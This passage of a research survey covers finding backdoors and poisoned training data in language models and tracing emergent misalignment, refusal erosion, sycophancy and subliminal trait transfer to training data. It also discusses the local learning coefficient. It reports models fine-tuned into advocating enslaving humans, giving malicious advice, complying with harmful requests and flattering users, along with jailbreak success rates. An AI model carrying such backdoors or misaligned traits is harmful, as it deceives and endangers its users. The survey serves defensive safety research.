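The method still works only once a triggered input arrives. An auditor checking a model before release would prefer to find the trigger in advance. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) released about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing how well auditors can do this. The auditor has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison, and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor.

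The simplest approach worked best. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to a set of test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger, which they had included among the candidates, ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. An auditor wouldn't know the trigger, and could try every token in a model's vocabulary but not every phrase. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and instead found strings that break the model's safety training in general, which exist for clean models too.

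Even a high success rate can mislead. In one model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the answer, so the trigger's top ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues had some success separating real triggers from such decoys with a second derivative, which measures how strongly the input affects the way a behaviour depends on the parameters. This derivative fell sharply for most of the planted triggers but not for most of the decoys.

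Some backdoors are triggered by a topic rather than a specific phrase. In one set of models, the behaviour appeared whenever the conversation was about a particular person. Other backdoors responded to more than the triggers they were trained on. For example, one trained on various ways of referring to one politician also responded to the names of other politicians. This makes the backdoor easier to find by chance, but it also makes it harder to tell exactly what the attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tried reliably finds every backdoor.

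### Filters that need no attribution

A developer who has the training data can also look for poisoned examples before seeing a bad output. Filters do this by using a network to check for unusual data.

Spectral filters rely on the trigger leaving a common mark. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains, a network that has learned the trigger represents the poisoned examples in a similar way, which creates a direction along which they stand apart from clean examples with the same label. The filter takes the network's internal representation $h_i$ of each example with that label, subtracts the average $\bar h$, finds the direction $u$ in which the results vary most, and gives each example the score

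$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot u\big)^2$$

Examples with unusually high scores may be poisoned. This method works only if the trigger accounts for more of the variation than anything else. Suppose clean examples have a variance of 1 in the trigger's direction and the trigger shifts an example by 10. If a share $p$ of the examples is poisoned, the total variance in that direction is $1 + 100\,p(1-p)$. With 5% poisoned, this is 5.75, which probably stands out. With 0.1% poisoned, it is 1.1, and an ordinary feature with a variance of 2 would hide it.

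Developers can compensate by looking at several directions, but the best number depends on the poisoning rate, which they don't know in advance. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), more than ten directions worked well at low poisoning rates, and three or fewer worked well at high ones. The usual settings were not the best in about two thirds of the attacks tested.

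Clustering filters divide the examples with each label into two groups and treat the smaller group as suspect. The standard algorithm always returns two groups, even when all the data is clean, so *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) treats the smaller group as suspect only if it contains at most 35% of the examples. Clustering also gets less reliable when the poisoned examples are very rare or make up the majority.

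Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate each example's gradient at the network's output layer and measure how evenly it spreads over different directions, without comparing examples with one another. They argue that a poisoned example's gradient spreads out more because the example has to teach the trigger while preserving normal behaviour. In 16 tests on a 7-billion-parameter language model, with 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the filter caught every poisoned example and the attack never worked afterwards. On one of the four datasets, a little under half of the flagged examples were clean, but removing them reduced accuracy only slightly.

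Networks learn backdoors more easily than ordinary tasks, and Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) use this in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They deliberately train a reference model on the backdoor and use it to recognise the poisoned examples. In their tests, this method removed backdoors almost perfectly.

None of these filters requires a theory of what networks learn, and on fine-tuning data they do what most people would want attribution to do. Pretraining data is a harder problem. The smallest share of poisoned data in the GradSentry tests was 1%, and Zhao and colleagues leave pretraining to future work. Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents if a typical document has 1,000 tokens. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the rest would flag about 260,000. The developer could easily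 discard them all, but could not read them all to find out what the attacker had planted.

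## Finding the training data behind unsafe behaviour nobody planted

Training data can also make a model unsafe when no attacker is involved. This happens in at least three ways:

- Some documents teach dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious.
- Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.
- Fine-tuning on ordinary, useful examples can weaken a model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests.

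A reader can recognise a document about making viruses more infectious. A programmer can recognise insecure code, but wouldn't expect training on it to change how a model talks about politics. Some ordinary examples can also weaken safety training, and attribution is most useful for finding these because reading them doesn't reveal their effect.

### Dangerous knowledge

A model learns how to grow a pathogen from text that explains how to grow pathogens, so a document's content is a good guide to what a model will learn from it. Developers can search for such documents by keyword, check them with a classifier, and delete the dangerous ones before pretraining starts. O'Brien and colleagues took this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), with models of 6.9 billion parameters. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering as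 one of the few safeguards that demonstrably resist later tampering. Refusal training is easier to undo because it leaves the knowledge in the model.

Researchers at Anthropic have also filtered pretraining data with classifiers. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that deleting whole documents is too crude. They prefer to leave individual dangerous tokens out of the loss or replace them with a placeholder.

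Attribution would add little here, because it needs a trained model that already contains the knowledge, and usually a gradient for every document. A classifier needs only the documents, so a developer can run it before training the model. Attribution might still help the developer find documents the classifier missed, if the trained model turned out to contain knowledge it shouldn't.

### Emergent misalignment

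In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code made it advocate enslaving humans and give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the prompts asked for it for educational purposes. Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning models on subtly harmful medical, legal and financial advice.

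Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients link the insecure code to the harmful answers. They took 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They then compared each example's gradient with the gradients of harmful answers that the fine-tuned model had given to questions unrelated to code. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, this happened 60.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

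The link appeared only after fine-tuning on insecure code had damaged the models. In the original models, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so a developer couldn't have used this signal to screen the code before training on it. Reddy and colleagues also did not confirm the link with a retraining test.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 20% of the advice removed. Removing a random 20% made almost no difference. Removing the advice with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the advice with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

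The scores are therefore informative, but they don't do much to fix the misalignment. All of the examples were bad advice, and most of them probably contributed. When Paulo and colleagues used the scores to select 5% of the data for training, examples from one extreme produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, but those from the other extreme still produced about 20%. The scores also worked best for the model used to compute them.

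A developer who only wants to remove the bad advice can use a classifier. When half the advice was bad, WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and responses, ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the attribution method EK-FAC. Attribution was more useful for identifying which bad examples contributed most to misalignment. When all the advice was bad, removing the examples WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate.

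Deleting whole examples may also be too crude. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, scored each token of a response by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. They then fine-tuned again on bad medical advice, leaving the high-scoring tokens out of the loss. Emergent misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while leaving out the same number of random tokens had no effect. In the Llama model, the high-scoring tokens tended to express unwarranted certainty rather than medical content. The scoring requires only the model's probabilities before and after fine-tuning, without gradients or a Hessian.

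### Attribution to a concept

An answer's topic and wording can distort influence scores based on its loss. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon. The answer also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions connected the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

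Kowal and colleagues replaced the loss with a measurement of the concept they cared about. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". If $a(x;w)$ is the activity at one layer for test input $x$, the property to explain becomes

$$\phi(w) = v \cdot a(x;w)$$

The rest of the influence formula stays the same, including the inverse Hessian, approximated with EK-FAC. A training example's influence is now its predicted effect on how strongly the trait is active. For the answer about revenge, this method identified data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

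They then simplified the formula until it needed no gradients:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature.
2. Ignore how the parameters connect the test input to the training example. This leaves $-v\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the activity at that layer.
3. Estimate $-g$ by the difference between the activity on the training answer $y$ and on the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt. The score is then $v\cdot(a(y)-a(y'))$, called the projection difference.
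4. Leave out the model's own answer, so that the score is just $v\cdot a(y)$. This is the vector filter.

Subtracting the model's own measurement can change the ranking. Suppose one training answer measures 3 along the "evil" direction, and the model's own answer would also have measured 3. Training on that example should hardly change the trait. Another training answer measures only 1, but the model's own answer would have measured −1, so training on it pushes the model towards the trait. The projection difference scores the two examples 0 and 2, while the vector filter scores them 3 and 1.

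On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about the same as ordinary influence functions. The projection difference took 142 seconds, and the vector filter took 57, making the filter about 20 times faster than Concept Influence. The actual advantage is larger because the times for the slower methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods by retraining. They used datasets in which half the examples contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. For the "evil" trait in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, and the faster methods often matched ordinary influence functions. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so the activity it produces may not point along $v$,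 even if training on it moves the model in that direction. The ranking of the methods also depended on the trait. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, the projection difference did best on two of the datasets.

The vector filter did best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues trained a model on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The harm was small to begin with, so we can't conclude much from the experiment about more serious problems.

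Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies a similar idea to a problem that nobody planted. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, OLMo 2 7B began complying with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Probes of its internal activity identified the training examples responsible, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour.

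All of these methods need a direction in the model's internal activity, but the developer doesn't always have to know the behaviour in advance. Goodfire also uses its method to discover unwanted behaviours that emerge during this later training. Kowal and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model with 33 million parameters, then looked for internal features that were new after the model learned it. Those features accurately separated the backdoor's training examples from ordinary ones, although the search used no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour.

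### Where the bad persona comes from

Fine-tuning a model on bad career advice can change its whole character. One explanation is that the model learned to represent villains and manipulators during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens those representations. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the text behind these representations.

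Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning than after harmless fine-tuning on the same subject. They then added candidate features to the internal activity of well-behaved models, and about 20% of the candidates produced misaligned answers. Adding the strongest one, which is normally active when someone tries to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, made 62% of a Gemma model's answers misaligned, while the highest rate from fine-tuning was 35%.

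Vetter and colleagues next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features. Descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces ranked near the top. Most of this is ordinary writing that a filter for dangerous content isn't meant to delete.

Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even after an AI model had cleaned them up into answers to prompts. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When an AI model used the documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, the rate rose to 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Random documents used the same way gave 4.0%, so the documents' content contributed to the misalignment, as did the question-and-answer format or the AI model's phrasing.

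This attribution is much weaker evidence than a retraining test would be. The developers of the four models had not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a substitute dataset. Their ranking shows which documents activate a feature, but testing whether those documents created it would require pretraining a model without them.

### Harmless-looking data that weakens refusals

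A small share of ordinary fine-tuning data can cause much of the damage to safety training. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, chosen by their gradients, made attacks on a model succeed over 70% of the time, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The chosen examples included many lists and mathematics questions.

Reddy and colleagues made this kind of search fast enough for a full dataset. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, calculates gradients for only the last four blocks of the network, compresses them to 64 numbers per layer, and ignores curvature. It processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe responses, and called the result SafeTulu.

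They then trained four models on the filtered data and attacked them with harmful requests, each followed by a string of tokens optimised to make the model comply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by an AI judge | 20% removed by an earlier gradient method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
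| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu did best every time, and the models mostly kept their abilities. This is good evidence that gradients can reveal something the judge missed when reading the examples. But the models trained on SafeTulu were still fairly easy to attack, and attacks spread over several conversation turns succeeded 36% to 43% of the time.

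Removing more data raised the attack success rate again, to 39% for the smaller Llama model when the filter removed 40% of the examples. This may be because the filter also deletes useful safety training data. It removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets meant to teach safe behaviour, including at least one plain refusal of a request for illegal pornography. The filter can remove refusals because gradient similarity partly reflects a response's subject, which a refusal can share with an unsafe response.

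The filter was also more likely to remove records of failed computer code and simple word problems. Reddy and colleagues treat these patterns as hints, because they haven't tested whether such examples weaken safety on their own.

### When no small group of examples is responsible

Sometimes almost every training example contributes a little to an unsafe behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that when a user objected to a correct answer, OLMo 3 7B dropped it 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the assistant giving in.

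The cause was which models wrote the answers. In half of the data, a large Qwen model had written all the preferred answers and a small one all the rejected answers. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%.

Using probes to remove up to 60,000 examples had only a weak effect. The developer could solve the problem by having different models write the answers, but would not have learned this from a ranking of individual examples.

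### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the hardest case to trace by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student still acquired the trait. This can also happen with harmful traits, and with code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

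According to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided both began as the same model. A simple case shows why. Let $w_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $w_0+\Delta$ the teacher's, with $\Delta$ small. If $g$ is the gradient of the network's output on some input, the teacher's output on it differs from the student's by about $g\cdot\Delta$. A gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student by $\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g$. The part of this step that points towards the teacher is proportional to

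$$\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g\cdot\Delta = \eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge 0$$

This holds for inputs on any topic. It doesn't show how much of the trait will transfer, and the effect can be fragile. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the effect disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) differed between training and testing.

Attribution doesn't depend on the text's meaning, so it could in principle work here. Weckbecker and colleagues tested this on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using three animals for each. They ranked number sequences, or individual tokens within them, by their estimated influence on whether the model named the animal, then retrained on different parts of the ranking.

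Ranking training sequences with EK-FAC worked well when a Qwen model had learned to prefer dogs. Training on the top 30% of sequences reproduced the full effect, and training on only the low-ranked sequences pushed the preference below its original level. The method worked much less well for elephants on the same model. EK-FAC gave a useful signal for individual tokens in all nine combinations of model and animal, but its signal for whole sequences was statistically indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine. Simpler comparisons of gradients performed worse, and Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the failures.

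A method that needs no gradients usually did better at the token level. It compares the teacher with similar models that prefer other animals, and marks the few places where those models would have chosen a different token. Investigators rarely have such models. Both methods also require knowing which trait to look for, but in practice the danger is a trait nobody has thought to test for.

Egan and colleagues try to find an unknown trait from the changes in a student's parameters. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task. The trait should change the parameters in nearly the same way each time, while the skills needed for the tasks vary. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the covariance of the changes across datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

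$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

When the trait and the skills vary independently, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the trait's average change is 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill's average change is 5 with a variance of 4. The skill makes up most of the plain average, but dividing by the variance gives the trait a weight of 100 and the skill a weight of 1.25.

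In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the changes learned on a tenth. This eliminated the animal preference with almost no loss of skill. Moving the model far along the same direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an investigator could discover the trait without guessing it first.

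The method doesn't identify the responsible training examples, and it always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. It also needs several datasets from the same teacher. In the experiments, the teacher had the same instruction to love an animal for every task, which made the trait unusually consistent. Egan and colleagues have not yet tested the method on traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors.

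## The local learning coefficient and what its readings show

The local learning coefficient describes the trained network itself, whereas most tracing methods start from a behaviour someone has noticed or a trait someone suspects. If the coefficient changes when new structure forms inside the network, developers might be able to use it to notice that structure before anyone knows what to look for.

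The coefficient, written $\lambda$, measures how plentiful good parameter settings are near the trained ones. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, the volume shrinks like a power of $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ is the exponent:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

Making the tolerance 100 times stricter cuts the volume by a factor of 100 if $\lambda = 1$, but only by a factor of 10 if $\lambda = \tfrac12$. A few small cases show what $\lambda$ depends on.

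| Loss near the minimum | Settings within $\varepsilon$ of it | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | a strip with width proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 |
| $u^4$ | an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $u^2v^2$ | a cross around the two axes, with area roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1/2 |

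Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds $\tfrac12$ to $\lambda$, each in which it rises as a fourth power adds $\tfrac14$, and a direction that doesn't change the loss adds nothing. (The logarithm in the last row doesn't affect the exponent.) If the data fix all $d$ parameters of a model, $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ is a kind of effective number of parameters. The model fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10 has $\lambda = \tfrac12$ whether it has one parameter or outputs the sum of two.

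Unlike curvature, the coefficient doesn't depend on the units used to measure a parameter. Measuring $u$ in units ten times larger, so that $u = 10s$, turns $u^2$ into $100s^2$, which makes the curvature 100 times greater but leaves $\lambda$ at a half.

### Why Bayesian learning favours a small coefficient

With $n$ training examples, the settings that still fit the data about as well as the best one are those whose loss is within roughly $1/n$ of the minimum. Their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The posterior probability of a whole region around a solution depends on both its volume and its loss $L$. The negative logarithm of its unnormalised probability, called the free energy, is approximately

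$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

The posterior gives the most probability to the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose two solutions have the same loss and coefficients of 3 and 5. With 1,000 examples, the simpler one gets about $1{,}000^2$, or a million, times as much probability, ignoring constant factors. If the losses differ, comparing the two free energies gives the earlier condition for when a simple shortcut gets more posterior probability.

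The same number appears in two other results. When a Bayesian learner averages its predictions over the posterior, and the model can represent the truth exactly, its expected error on new data is about $\lambda/n$. The second result, which Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, is about compression. One way to send a dataset is to describe a model and then encode the data with it. With a suitable code, the message is about $\lambda \log n$ longer than it would be if the sender and receiver already knew the true distribution. For a million examples and $\lambda = 50$, that is about 1,000 extra bits. A solution with a small coefficient takes less space to describe because its parameters need less precision.

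These results concern new data from the same source as the training data. Levine points out that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one, or that people can understand how that solution works.

### Gradient descent isn't Bayesian updating

The free-energy formula describes what happens as more data comes in, whereas training often goes over the same data repeatedly.

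Grokking shows the difference clearly. A network that groks memorises its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets them right. The dataset stays the same, so $n$ never changes. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore use the theory only to compare the memorising and generalising solutions, and rely on experiments to see when training moves between them. In his conversation with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet accepted that no theorem justifies treating training steps as a growing dataset.

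The starting weights are another problem. A deep linear network, which has no nonlinear functions, learns in stages if its initial weights are very small. With larger initial weights, it skips those stages and behaves more as the neural tangent kernel describes. The natural counterpart of the starting weights in the Bayesian account is the prior, the distribution before any data, which enters the free energy only through a term that doesn't grow with $n$. When Filan raised this, Murfet guessed that the term could still be large enough to matter at the amounts of data used in experiments.

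One reply is that gradient descent resembles Bayesian inference. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate often behaves like Langevin sampling from a posterior, because its random batches add noise. Levine cites a derivation of gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. These results give the reply some support, but a real training run may be far too short to visit distant solutions in proportion to their posterior probability.

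Small models also provide evidence. In a toy model that stores more features than it has dimensions, Murfet and colleagues found that gradient descent seemed to do what the posterior favoured. In deep linear networks, the estimated coefficient jumps at each stage of learning. The theory is incomplete even for these networks, because between jumps the network sits near a saddle, a point from which the loss can still fall in some directions, and the usual definition of $\lambda$ works only at a minimum. Levine lists finding the right definition for saddles as an open problem.

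Murfet's other reply is more useful for by-products. The coefficient describes the shape of the loss and how the loss changes when someone disturbs the weights, however the network was trained. If its readings keep matching changes that researchers can confirm by other means, Murfet expects the missing proof to seem of little practical importance. This is a fair defence of using the coefficient as a measuring instrument, but it doesn't help anyone predict which of two solutions training will find, especially if the solutions are far apart in parameter space.

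### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in millions of dimensions. The usual estimator, which Lau and colleagues developed, samples settings near the trained parameters $w^*$ and records how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average sampled loss} - L(w^*)\big)$$

The samples come from a posterior proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-n\beta\,L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\big)$$

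The inverse temperature $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours a low loss, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull towards $w^*$, as in the Bayesian influence function. In theory, $\beta = 1/\ln n$ is the right choice for large $n$. Researchers also have to choose the step size, the number of steps and how many early steps to discard. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses $n\beta = 1.77$, $\gamma = 0.012$ and a step size of 0.000025 for one attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. It uses two chains of 160 steps each.

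To see how these choices affect the reading, suppose the loss is exactly quadratic. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, the samples have variance $1/(n\beta\mu + \gamma)$, so the average rise in loss is half of $\mu/(n\beta\mu+\gamma)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ and adding up the directions gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{a\mu_i}{1 + a\mu_i}, \qquad a = \frac{n\beta}{\gamma}$$

Here $a$ is the inverse temperature times $1/\gamma$, the variance the pull alone would give. Suppose three directions have curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0. The true coefficient is 1, because the data constrain two of them. With $a = 100$, the first direction contributes 0.495, the second 0.25 and the third nothing, so the reading is about 0.745. With $a = 1$ the reading is 0.255, and with $a = 10{,}000$ it is 0.995.

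So the estimator counts the directions whose curvature is well above $1/a$. If $a$ is too small for any direction to pass that threshold, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{a}{2}\sum\mu_i$, which is the total curvature multiplied by a constant.

Although $\lambda$ can't be negative, a reading can be if training stopped short of a minimum, which is usual for large models. Suppose a model has a single parameter, its loss has curvature 1, and training stopped 0.2 short of the minimum. With $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, the sampled settings have a lower loss on average than the trained one, and the estimate is about −1.5.

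Checking the estimator is hard because mathematicians have worked out exact coefficients for only a few kinds of network. For deep linear networks, the estimates agree with the exact values at up to 100 million parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives bounds for networks with one hidden layer, which can expose estimates that are too high. One example is a network with one input, ten hidden units that use the smooth function swish, and one output, where the data are pure noise. The network has 20 weights, so counting parameters would suggest $\lambda = 10$. Where all the weights are zero, the upper bound is 1.75, so a much higher estimate there would be wrong.

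No such check exists for a large language model. Murfet thought the absolute readings for language models were probably wrong, but was more confident that changes in the readings reflect something real.

### Readings from trained networks

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the coefficient through the training of small transformers. In language models with about 3 million parameters, it revealed four or five stages, most of which are hard to see in the loss curve. According to Kurumadani, many of the stages coincided with interpretable changes in the networks' behaviour and internal computations. Murfet reported similar stages in early results from GPT-2 Small, which has over 100 million parameters.

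Sharp stages may be harder to find in bigger models. Murfet explained to Filan that a large network learns many unrelated things at once. It may be at a turning point in one skill while it steadily memorises the names of US presidents, so the loss, and possibly any other measurement of the whole network, keeps changing smoothly.

Researchers can get round this by freezing every weight except those in one attention head and estimating the coefficient for that head alone. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used these restricted coefficients to study how the heads of a small language model specialise during training. But the restricted coefficients don't add up to the coefficient for the whole network. With the loss $(u+v)^2$, freezing either parameter gives a coefficient of 1/2, so the two restricted coefficients sum to 1, but the coefficient with both parameters free is also 1/2.

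Urdshals and colleagues checked the estimates independently on larger models. They compressed checkpoints of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits, and measured how much they could compress each one before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated coefficients tended to be harder to compress. With fewer bits per weight as the compression method, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates measure some kind of complexity in models this large, where nobody knows the true coefficients.

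Cullen and colleagues measured the coefficient during grokking. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on arithmetic modulo 53, repeating the training with 100 random seeds. The network soon fitted the training examples but did badly on unseen examples for a long time. The coefficient, which they estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the unseen examples improved. Training accuracy hardly changed meanwhile, but someone with only the training data could have seen from the coefficient that the network was reorganising.

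The trace of the Hessian, which measures total curvature, would have shown nearly the same thing. It rose and fell with the coefficient until the network had generalised. After that, the trace rose while the coefficient kept falling.

The measured fall is better evidence than the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive to explain it. For this network, their formula for a memorising solution gives at most about 27,000, while their formula for a typical late solution gives about 81,000. The first formula holds the first layer fixed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Cullen and colleagues also allow that the network may use far fewer distinct hidden units than it has, which would lower the late figure.

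In grokking, a falling coefficient accompanied an improvement because the simpler solution was the right one, which might not be the case in the coin game.

### A test against a known circuit

Researchers can check whether these readings reflect what a network is doing only if they know from another source what its parts do. To get that knowledge for Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues chose the task of closing nested brackets. The known correct method is to keep a stack of the brackets still open and close the most recent one.

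Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets only moderately well. At the end of training, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too.

The model's 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position in the text separately. Ji and colleagues removed components, restored them and altered their outputs to see which ones mattered. They identified a circuit of 26 components that encode each bracket, update the stack, look up the required type, convert it into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. Deleting the stack information from the components that write it cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random information of the same size hardly changed accuracy.

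They then measured the loss geometry of all 144 components at 154 checkpoints. Their loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original and altered models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This loss puts each checkpoint exactly at a minimum, so negative readings can't occur. The curvatures $\mu_i$ are then those of the Fisher information, and their sum is the Fisher trace. They compared each component's geometry with its causal effect, meaning how far the predictions moved when they set the component's output to zero.

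Changes in a component's Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in its causal effect. The median partial rank correlation across all components was 0.51, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components.

The Fisher trace and the causal effects mostly followed the same trend across the model, so this result is less encouraging about individual components than it looks. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's trace with the median causal effect across the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50. When they compared absolute levels instead of changes, the median correlation was only 0.15.

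Two other measurements were more specific to each component. One measures how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly. It tracked causal effect almost perfectly, at 0.97, which isn't very surprising because the causal test also scales the output, but all the way to zero.

The other was the quadratic estimate of the coefficient with $a$ set to a million, which counts constrained directions. Changes in this count correlated at 0.40 with changes in the component's own causal effect and only 0.13 with the model-wide median. The correlation was much weaker for the components that matter most here, at 0.09 inside the bracket circuit compared with 0.47 outside it.

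A one-parameter example shows how the coefficient $\lambda$ can stay the same while a component grows. Suppose a component's output is $sw$, with $w$ trained to 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12 s^2(w-1)^2$. Then $\lambda$ is a half for any $s$ above zero. Removing the component raises the loss by $\tfrac12 s^2$, so if $s$ grows from 1 to 10, this increase becomes 100 times as large, but $\lambda$ doesn't change. Ji and colleagues think something similar happened in the circuit, where components grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained.

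### What the estimate adds to curvature

In singular learning theory, $\lambda$ depends on the curvature of the loss and also on how the loss behaves where the curvature is zero. Ji and colleagues could measure the second contribution by comparing the true loss with its quadratic approximation at the same sampled settings. They required the samples to stay in a region where the model's predictions hardly change, with a divergence of at most 0.02 and further limits on loss and accuracy.

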